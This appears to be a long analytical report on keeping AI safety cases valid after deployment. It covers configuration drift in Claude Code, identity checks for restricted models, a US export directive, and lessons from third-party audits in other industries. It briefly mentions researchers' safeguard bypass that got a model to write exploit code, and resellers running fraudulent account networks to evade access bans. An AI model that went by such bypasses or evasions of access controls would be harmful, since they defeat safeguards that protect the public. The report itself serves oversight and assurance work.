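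Detecting the compiler bug requires a test that runs the same calculation on each type of hardware and compares the results. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and holds them to what it calls strict equivalence standards, but passing a test on an Nvidia chip doesn't show that a Google chip works correctly. Software developer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that the test in Anthropic's report only printed its outputs. Such a test helps an engineer reproduce the bug, but it can't alert anyone if the bug returns.

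### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In 2026, Anthropic had similar trouble deploying its own models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming assistant, Claude Code, to three changes in the product. The API wasn't affected, so tests run on the models through the API would have missed the problems.

| Change | In effect | Reported result | Check that could have caught it |
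|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Comparison of the effort setting with the tested value |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning after a long pause | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive answers | A count of deletion instructions in each session's requests |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation | A broader set of tests before release |

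Anthropic had tested the lower effort setting, found that it slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, and told users about the change within the product. It later added notices at start-up and an easier way to change the setting, but most users kept the default.

Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away, but the deletion bug meant it kept clearing it at every turn. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. But each affected request contained the faulty instruction, so a simple rule about how often it may appear would have exposed the bug without anyone judging the quality of the answers.

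The length limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. A comparison of the live prompt with the approved one would also have passed, because Anthropic had approved the new text. The drop appeared only when staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. An approved configuration may therefore differ from the one a safety claim is based on, so a safety case should identify the exact prompt that the provider tested.

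Customers can look for this kind of drift in their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but it describes similar symptoms.

### What each remedy costs and misses

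Checking every request, as AWS does for data retention, comes closest to removing the gap. Each assumption would need its own rule, and someone would have to update the rules after every legitimate change. An outdated rule could block a patient's urgent question. The check also misses faults that occur after a request passes, such as the routing fault of 2025.

A lock prevents the change rather than detecting it. AWS customers can adopt an organisation-wide policy that stops anyone from setting the retention mode to anything except "none". A similar lock on the system prompt would have stopped the health company's engineer from deleting the emergency text. The remaining risk is that an administrator changes the lock.

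Sampling is cheaper and works well against violations that affect every request. If the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and the operator inspects a random 1% of them, it will probably find a missing emergency text within minutes. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 is another matter. The chance of catching it in a day's sample of 100 is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.10

so it would take about ten days on average. A test that also needs to judge the quality of each answer would take longer.

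Change notices take very little effort, but they cover only changes the sender knows about. Anthropic couldn't have warned its customers about the serving bugs in early August, and xAI's management presumably didn't know about the prompt change in advance. A notice also helps only if someone acts on it. For the health assistant, the contract could require the provider to give 30 days' warning of a new classifier, and the health company to repeat a fixed set of tests within that time. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, and they leave the least time for testing.

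Version pinning means requesting one fixed version of the model instead of the newest one. This prevents a planned upgrade from changing the assistant, but the deployer misses improvements and has to repeat the tests when the provider retires the version. The servers, the classifiers and the deployer's own code can still change, and such changes caused most of the incidents described here.

Anthropic's remedies after the Claude Code problems include broader tests for each model whenever the system prompt changes. The company also wants more staff to use the same build as the public. For changes that might reduce a model's intelligence, it will add waiting periods and gradual rollouts. A gradual rollout limits how many people a bad change affects, but while it lasts, two configurations are in use. A safety case has to cover both, or exclude the users who receive the new one.

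### Safety cases that expire or update themselves

An expiry date forces someone to review the safety case again. If nobody checks anything between renewals, a case that expires after a year is no better than a yearly check, which leaves the deployment in violation 42% of the time at λ = 0.1. A shorter period reduces this but takes more staff time, and renewal helps only if someone reviews the case rather than just changing the date.

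A case can also expire at a re-evaluation trigger, such as a different classifier or an edited prompt. This suits the incidents better than expiry after a set time, because changes caused them. But it could be demanding, since a case tied to the newest version of Fable would have lapsed twice between June and late November 2026. The case should state what happens when it lapses, since a health service may be unable to switch off its assistant overnight. One option is to return to the last tested configuration, if the provider still offers it.

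In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes using software to update a safety case automatically. Each claim becomes a machine-readable record that contains the property, how it is measured, the result, and the conditions under which it holds. The record also includes a hash of the component the developer tested. When a component changes, the software repeats only the checks for claims that depend on it. It can block a release if the new results break a rule.

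Zhao illustrates this with an invented chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The original 8,000 documents have an accuracy of 0.95, and the company adds 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates a new figure without retesting the whole collection:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This describes the collection but not necessarily the answers. If half of all questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents used to answer them all would be 0.875.

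After launch, a monitoring service tests a sample of 1,000 live answers. The error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, which exceeds a limit of 3% and triggers an alert. Because it also exceeds 4%, the software automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot. However, Zhao suggests the rate rose because users have started asking about topics the documents don't cover well. The previous version would receive the same questions, so restoring it might not help.

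The example also leaves out false alarms. Even if the true error rate stayed at 2%, a sample of 1,000 would reach the 3% limit about 2% of the time by chance. With a new sample every day, this would mean about seven false alarms a year.

The health assistant presents the opposite difficulty because its dangerous answers are supposed to be so rare. At the promised rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain no dangerous ones about 90% of the time. If the rate rose tenfold, the sample would still contain none 37% of the time. An automatic safety case for the assistant therefore couldn't depend on such samples alone. It would also have to track the assumptions behind the promised rate, and only the configuration assumptions can be checked on every request.

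## Checking who the users are

"Users are adults" and "users are vetted security researchers" are assumptions about people, but a request identifies at most an account. A request to the health assistant, for example, doesn't include the age of the person who typed it. To check either assumption, somebody has to connect the account to a person, usually starting from an identity document.

### Four links between a document and a request

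The first link connects the document to a person. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical check, in which the user needs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Software turns the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares that with the document, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. A match shows that someone who looks like the photo had the document that day, so a sibling's passport or a good forgery might get through. Anthropic accepts passports and driver's licences. Both give a date of birth, but a licence usually doesn't show nationality.

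The second link connects the person to an account. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person may verify only one account or organisation. Without such a limit, one willing person could verify accounts for hundreds of strangers.

Resellers can hide who is using a model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it found that AI labs got around this by buying access from proxy services, which spread their traffic over networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and that new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned. If every account needed its own verified person, that network would have needed more than 20,000 people or convincing sets of documents, which would have made the fraud much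 more expensive, though not impossible.

The third link connects the account to a session, the period of use after someone signs in. It failed in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release, according to Fortune (2026). Members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced a limited test. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. They also had to guess a web address, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026). The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cybersecurity, and Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The contractor's employee would presumably have passed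 an identity check, because the employee was a real person with a legitimate account.

A hardware security key, a small device that stores a secret needed for signing in, makes this kind of sharing harder because a stolen password is not enough to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* likewise distinguishes the identity check, which ties a person to the account, from the key, which protects later logins. Neither stops the owner from handing an unlocked laptop to a friend. API keys are weaker still, because they are strings of text that a company's software sends with each request, and anyone with a copy can use them.

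The fourth link connects a deployer to its end users, and the provider usually has no part in it. All requests from the health assistant arrive under the health company's account, so the provider can't tell from them whether the company checked its users' identities.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government export control directive required it to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no means of checking its users' nationality. The directive also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according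 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that night. It later explained that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, which got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and smaller models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It argued that such a narrow bypass didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, who called the order "cartoonish", and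 Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its models like munitions.

The order's condition was unusually hard to meet. Anthropic would have needed a document showing nationality from every direct user, and it had no time to collect them. It also had no direct contact with many users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that such a rule can extend to foreign employees and contractors who use a model through a company's internal tools, and to software agents that pass requests to it automatically. A company whose software always adopted the newest model might have been using Fable 5 without having decided to.

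The third difficulty was that the directive allowed no exceptions. Suppose 100 million foreign nationals used Fable 5 and Anthropic had a check that identified 99% of them. One million would still have had access, in breach of the legal ban on "any foreign national". A safety claim about average risk, by contrast, might still hold at that error rate.

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. A list of named organisations is much easier to check than the nationality of everyone who works for them, although Anthropic's account doesn't explain how those organisations were to treat their foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, before anyone had found a way to meet the nationality condition, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had its new classifier ready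 by then but announced no nationality check.

### What Anthropic's identity terms cover

Anthropic had already published terms that mention identity checks. PPC Land dates them to 8 June, four days before the directive, so they can't have been a response to it. They took effect on 8 July, a week after Fable 5 returned.

Under these terms, Anthropic may ask users to confirm their age or identity. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts (Free, Pro and Max). The change doesn't apply to the Team and Enterprise plans or to the Developer Platform, through which businesses use the API. The terms therefore exclude the accounts most likely to serve people other than the account holder.

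Even for consumers, the terms allow Anthropic to run a check but don't require it to. Anthropic's help page says identity checks are being rolled out for "a few use cases", with users prompted when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users will face a check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. The Miami Herald notes that Claude's minimum age of 18 has long been in the small print. A safety case can cite the new terms as evidence that Anthropic can ask for proof of age, but not that its consumer users are adults.

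Anthropic also verifies some organisations. It asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and for photo ID from whoever completes the check. The health company could pass easily, since it is a real business with real staff. Anthropic would then know who is responsible for the account, but a ten-year-old could still be using the app.

### OpenAI's tiers for security work

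OpenAI has gone further with users who defend computer systems. In February 2026 it launched a programme for them called Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now runs under the name Daybreak. It did so because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on who makes it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from an engineer fixing a product or from someone planning to attack it.

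Approved users get fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code exploiting it. With trusted access, the same model wrote a working demonstration, and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the attack against a live test server. For approved users, the developer therefore relies on a user-population assumption in place of some refusals. If the assumption is false, someone who should not have been approved gets a model that refuses less.

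| Access | Main checks | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Government ID, minimum age of 18, paid plan, physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Blue, organisation | Business verification and a review of its planned security work | The same |
| Daybreak Red, organisation | Separate eligibility review and enforced single sign-on | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
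| GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations | Separate approval and, by default, API requests only from listed network addresses | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

For individuals, these checks cover the first three links well. The key must hold a secret that nobody can copy from it, so a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. When the user registers the key, OpenAI verifies signed information about the key's model. A user who loses one key can sign in with another or start a recovery process that includes a 48-hour wait.

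But the requirement is recent. In August, OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 September to register a key, and later moved the deadline to 1 October. A safety case written in the summer couldn't have assumed that every approved individual had registered a key. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process and asked those users to apply again. It hasn't explained the fault, but anyone who had counted those accounts as properly verified would have had to correct their count.

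Checks on organisations depend more on trust. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest that their sign-in systems resisted phishing, instead of enrolling each employee in OpenAI's account protection. An attestation is only as reliable as the customer's honesty and record-keeping. The network restriction on GPT-6 Cyber is stronger evidence, because a stolen API key won't work from an unlisted address, though a dishonest employee could still use it from a listed one.

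None of these checks establishes that the work is authorised. A security consultant with a genuine passport and a hardware key can still probe a system without its owner's permission. Applicants describe their professional use, but verifying their identity does not confirm what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the identity and use-case requirements "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI combines them with its other safeguards, which still block requests for things like credential theft.

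OpenAI deals with the fourth link mostly by forbidding it. Approved customers may not put Daybreak into customer-facing products, resell it or pass outside users' requests through it. OpenAI's terms for participants allow a customer to give access only to its own personnel and require it to report any suspected unauthorised use immediately. A customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues, without the usual limit on liability. This gives customers a good reason to comply, but it doesn't let OpenAI detect a breach, since a client's request sent through an internal project could look just like an employee's.

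### Customers whose traffic OpenAI cannot see

Identity checks matter more when the provider can't review what people do afterwards. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, April 2026) warned that OpenAI might limit "no-visibility uses" of its permissive models, such as zero data retention. OpenAI was especially concerned about third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

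The rules have since become more specific. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, API projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally need Private Safety Processing, which still sends OpenAI limited alerts. Customers who want Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI therefore knows before the first request which company it has approved, even when AWS runs the model. For some projects it may later learn of a suspicious pattern, but neither the approval nor the alerts tell it which employee was typing.

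Project approval is easy to verify from records. Each request to OpenAI's API specifies a Daybreak tier, and OpenAI rejects or restricts requests from projects without approval. OpenAI can therefore check on every request that only approved projects receive reduced refusals, which makes this a configuration assumption. However, the safety case relies on the assumption that only vetted defenders receive reduced refusals, and that depends on all the links described above.

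### How much traffic the checks cover

A provider might report that it has verified 95% of its direct accounts. Suppose that direct use makes up 40% of its traffic and the rest comes through deployers who verify nobody. These numbers are invented, but the sum works the same way with real ones:

coverage = 0.95 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.38

Only 38% of the traffic comes from accounts with a verified person behind them. Verifying every remaining direct account would raise this to just 40%. If deployers responsible for half of the indirect traffic began verifying 80% of their users, coverage would rise much further:

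0.95 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.62

The provider would then need some way of checking those deployers' procedures.

The 38% also assumes that verified and unverified accounts send the same number of requests on average, but a reseller's account can send far more than an ordinary one. If the unverified 5% of accounts sent 30% of the direct traffic, coverage would be 0.70 × 0.40, or 28%. A safety case should therefore include counts of requests as well as accounts.

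How much partial coverage helps depends on the assumption being checked. Children don't usually choose an app because of how its model provider verifies accounts, so the provider could sample the uncovered traffic and estimate how many of its users are children. But attackers look for unguarded routes, so if a provider verifies its direct customers and ignores its deployers, some attackers will move to the deployers, and the reduction in misuse may be much smaller than 38%. Under the June directive, 38% coverage would not have helped at all.

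The provider cannot itself check any of the health assistant's users, because neither it nor the cloud company has a relationship with them. Any evidence about their ages has to come from the health company.

### Are the health assistant's users adults?

The health company has three main options at sign-up. It can ask for a date of birth, which a child can invent. It can check an identity document, which has the weaknesses already described. Or it can use age estimation, in which software guesses someone's age from a photo of their face.

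An average error in years isn't enough to judge an age estimator. One that is off by three years on average could easily tell a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old and still do badly with 17- and 19-year-olds. The health company needs to know what share of under-18s would pass and what share of adults would fail at its chosen threshold. Anthropic's help page on verification lists reasons a check can fail, such as a blurry photo, but gives no error rates. The rates in the following example are invented, but a real safety case would need rates measured for the specific product and for users like the assistant's.

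The first step is to work out how many children the safety claim can tolerate. Suppose the provider's tests found 0.8 dangerous answers per 10,000 for adults, and that answers to children are k times as likely to be dangerous. If children ask a share c of all questions, the overall rate is

0.8 × (1 + c(k − 1)) per 10,000

If k is 10, the rate stays within the promised 1 in 10,000 as long as c is at most about 2.8%. The provider can't measure k with its existing tests, because it wrote all the questions as adults would ask them.

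Suppose 100,000 people try to sign up, and 5,000 are children. If the company didn't check ages and children asked as many questions as adults, the rate would be 1.16 per 10,000 and the claim would be false. The company could require an estimated age of at least 18, or at least 25 to allow for errors in the estimate.

| | Estimated age of at least 18 | Estimated age of at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
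| Children who pass (invented rates of 20% and 2%) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Adults who fail (invented rates of 5% and 30%) | 4,750 | 28,500 |
| Children's share of accounts | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Share of accounts that children borrow from adults | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Children's share of questions | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Dangerous answers per 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The table assumes that children borrow 2% of the adults' accounts and ask half of the questions on those accounts. At the lower bar, borrowed accounts then produce nearly as many of the children's questions as the estimator's errors do, and at the higher bar they produce most of them. Improving the estimator further would achieve little, because it checks a face once, at sign-up, and the remaining errors happen later. The company could repeat the check periodically, but this would annoy honest users, and a parent could still pass it for a child.

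In this example the lower bar is enough. The higher one turns away 23,750 more adults, or sends them to a document check, to lower the rate from 0.95 to 0.88 dangerous answers per 10,000. Different numbers could easily reverse that result. If k were 20, the rate would be about 1.1 with the lower bar and 0.97 with the higher one.

The overall rate also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. With k at 10, a child who gets through faces 8 dangerous answers per 10,000, whichever bar the company chooses. The provider's claim could be true even if those children are at much greater risk than it suggests.

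### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks collect information that people can't easily change if it leaks, such as a face template. Anthropic leaves the ID images and selfies with its contractor, Persona, and limits how Persona may use them. Anthropic can access the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal. If many services require identity checks, a few contractors may hold a great deal of identity data. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about this. The chat service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and reversed the decision after users objected, according to The Next Web.

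Identity checks would pose a greater privacy risk than usual for the health assistant, because a breach could connect someone's name to questions about an illness. The company could reduce this risk by having a contractor confirm only that the user is over 18 and by keeping no names itself. This would support the age assumption equally well, but the company would find it harder to investigate shared accounts later because it wouldn't know who the account holder was.

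Other people can't pass the checks at all. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs or temporary paper ones. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification. In August it allowed no retries or appeals, though it now lets some applicants try again. A security researcher who fails can still use the ordinary models, but an adult who fails the health assistant's check may get no advice, or may ask a chatbot that nobody has tested on medical questions. Neither outcome would appear in the provider's danger rate.

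The health company might do better to spend the money on testing the assistant with questions from teenagers and changing the answers until they are safe for that group too. The safety case could then replace "users are adults" with a weaker assumption, such as "users are at least 13". Fewer users would violate that assumption, and the company wouldn't have to turn away any adults. OpenAI doesn't have this option in its security programme, because nobody can make a working exploit safe for everyone who might receive it. The case for collecting identity documents is therefore much stronger there, even though the checks will miss some people.

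## Auditing the businesses that build on a model

The provider has to get evidence about the health assistant's users from the health company, and can either trust the company's account or send someone to check it. In an audit, an outsider inspects the deployer's systems, records and staff. This might reveal conditions that don't appear in any request, such as what happens to an answer after the model produces it. Companies in other industries have supervised the businesses downstream of them for years, with mixed results.

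### Facebook's developers

Facebook allowed outside developers to build apps that collected data about the apps' users and those users' friends. According to a complaint by the US Justice Department (2019), Facebook generally didn't vet developers before giving them access. They "simply had to check a box" to accept Facebook's policies. The complaint alleges that millions of developers had access and that Facebook didn't track the data in any systematic way.

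One researcher sold information about tens of millions of Facebook users to Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics firm. The SEC (2019), the US securities regulator, alleged that Facebook knew this by December 2015 but described such misuse to investors as a hypothetical risk until March 2018. The declarations had failed, but Facebook didn't correct the statements that depended on them. A provider could make the same mistake by closing a dishonest deployer's account without revising its safety case.

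In a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) also requires an independent assessor to examine Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The FTC explains that the assessor must rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not primarily on managers' assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.

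This assessor audits Facebook, not the developers. The equivalent for AI would be an audit of how well the provider supervises its deployers, which is much cheaper than visiting every deployer but gives only indirect evidence about any one of them. The order also defines an incident as a case in which Facebook has confirmed that a third party probably misused the data of at least 500 users. This definition is usefully specific, but it excludes any misuse that Facebook never investigates.

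### Security assessments of merchants

Payment-card companies require an outside assessment of any business that handles more than a million card transactions a year, according to Data Protection Report, a legal blog. The assessor checks the business against PCI DSS, an industry security standard. Assessors compete for this work and treat the businesses they assess as clients, so a strict assessor risks losing clients to a lenient one.

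The FTC (2016) evidently had this in mind when it ordered nine assessors, including PricewaterhouseCoopers and Verizon's security business, to explain how they worked. It asked how they dealt with the companies they assessed, what percentage of clients they found compliant, and what else they sold, such as forensic investigations.

The FTC's announcement contains no answers, so it doesn't show how often assessors passed merchants with poor security. Even the overall pass rate would be hard to interpret, since 95% could mean that most merchants were careful or that assessors missed problems. To find out which, a second assessor would have to repeat some of the work.

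### Site checks on exported goods

An exporter of sensitive technology often relies on the buyer's statement of who will use it and for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, tests some of these statements by sending an officer to check whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as intended. The government pays for the inspection, so a buyer can't choose a lenient inspector.

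These checks are still rare. Figures in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) show 642 such visits for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports. The export total appears to include ordinary goods as well as controlled ones, so the rate of checks on controlled goods was presumably higher.

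Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. Staff had missed the deadlines for closing the other 76, half of which had been open for more than a year. In 13 of these cases they hadn't put a buyer with an unsatisfactory result on the watch list, and in five they hadn't opened a preliminary investigation. Managers learned about the backlog from the inspector general, because their software doesn't send reminders and someone has to look up each case by hand.

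Public funding doesn't guarantee an impartial inspector either. For checks on exported firearms, BIS borrowed staff from the International Trade Administration, whose job includes promoting American exports. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that, without guidance for these staff, BIS couldn't be confident they were qualified and impartial.

If a BIS officer can't complete a check, perhaps because the buyer won't cooperate, the result is "unverified", which counts as unsatisfactory. The same rule would suit AI audits well, so a deployer whose logs have gone missing should also get an unsatisfactory result.

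### The audits at Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,130 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building in the previous two years.

*Lost in Translation* (Doorey, 2025) describes audits documented in the court record of a lawsuit against Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. Loblaw's code required suppliers to obey the law and keep a safe workplace, and Loblaw hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas to audit New Wave, which made Loblaw's clothes in Rana Plaza. The factory paid $1,200 for the basic audit. For another $2,000, Bureau Veritas would have checked the building's construction and structural integrity, but Loblaw chose the basic version.

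The 2011 audit reported 21 violations, and the 2012 audit reported nine more. Both noted a missing factory licence, and the 2011 report included photographs of the illegally built upper floors. Neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up. Loblaw could have, since its orders made up about half of New Wave's work.

A different company, an Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland, audited another factory in the building in June 2012. According to *More for show than safety*, by the human rights organisation ECCHR, structural safety was outside the auditor's remit, but its report still described the quality of construction as good. ECCHR brought a complaint against the auditor, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, readers would have been better off if the report had not commented on the building. According to HuffPost's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings*, the head of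 the scheme behind the audit said its auditors weren't building engineers and couldn't have found the structural faults.

The complaint ended without a settlement. The German government office that handled it recommended that the industry discuss whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to OECD Watch.

An Ontario judge dismissed the lawsuit against Loblaw in 2017, ruling that the retailer had no responsibility to protect New Wave's workers and no control over the factory's management. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal in 2019. Doorey objects that a code of conduct makes sense only if the company behind it can influence its suppliers. An AI provider that cites its usage policy as evidence of safe deployment faces the same objection, and needs to show what it did when somebody broke the policy.

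### The Gujarat experiment

Bureau Veritas reported violations that nobody acted on. Auditors can also hide violations. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which measured how often auditors did this and whether better incentives would stop them.

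Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions on about one day in each of three seasons. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the measurements properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000.

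The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
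| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the repeats |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants in the usual system without warning the auditors. This let the team compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

Auditors in the usual system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat measurements were above it. Auditors put 73% of plants' particle readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the repeat measurements fell. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the repeat measurements.

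The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once gave higher, more realistic readings under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the usual one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the usual system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

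The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. These plants also faced the greatest risk of a penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a penalty was likely.

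Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so nobody knows which part had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, which suggests that the money mattered. They argue that the parts support each other. For instance, a higher fee without repeat measurements would have let auditors keep the extra money.

### An audit of one day and an audit of six months

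An auditor who visits the health company can confirm that the sign-up page checks ages, that the classifier is on and that the company has a procedure for approving changes to the prompt. This is evidence of how the controls are designed and what state they were in on the day of the visit. To find out whether they worked from January to June, the auditor has to examine what happened on a sample of dates in that period.

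Accountants who report on the controls of software and cloud companies make the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. A provider that accepts a deployer's report should check which type it is.

One-day audits are especially weak when the company knows the date. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could have run its cleaning equipment just for the visit. A garment worker in Bangladesh told HuffPost that factory owners coached staff on what to say to auditors. The scheme that covered the TÜV Rheinland audit kept the results of a single visit valid in its database for three years.

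An audit of operation needs records that the deployer couldn't have rewritten afterwards. The health company could send the auditor a hash of its log every night. The hash reveals nothing about the conversations, but if someone later edited the log for 14 March, its hash would no longer match the one the auditor received that night. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the log was complete when the company hashed it.

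### What a run of clean audits shows

Suppose a share p of deployers is breaking a condition, and the provider audits n of them at random. If every audit catches any breach there is, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest breach rate that is still plausible, set this to 5% and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

Sixty clean audits rule out, with 95% confidence, a breach rate above about 5%, but they can't show that the rate is zero.

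| Random audits, all clean | Highest plausible breach rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The total number of deployers hardly matters unless the sample includes a large share of them. Sixty audits are as informative about 100,000 deployers as about 2,000. If one of the 60 audits finds a breach, the upper limit on the breach rate rises to about 8%.

The rule fails if audits miss breaches. When an audit catches a breach with probability d, the limit becomes

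p ≈ 3/(n × d)

The Gujarat audits give an idea of what d might be. In the usual system, about 44% of repeat measurements were over the limit, but auditors reported only about 16% of readings as over it. Even if all of those reports were correct, the auditors caught only about 35% of violations. At that rate, 60 clean audits could not rule out a breach rate as high as 14%. The same calculation for the new system gives a catch rate of about 86% and an upper bound of 5.8% on the breach rate. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors therefore lowered the bound more than doubling the number of audits would have.

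The sample also has to be random. BIS picks risky shipments, which is a sensible way to catch violators but can't give the violation rate for all exports. The same limit may apply to the US State Department's checks on defence exports. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable, and under a third in 2025. If officials chose those cases because something looked wrong, most buyers could still be honest. A provider could split its budget between random audits to estimate the breach rate and targeted ones to follow up suspicions.

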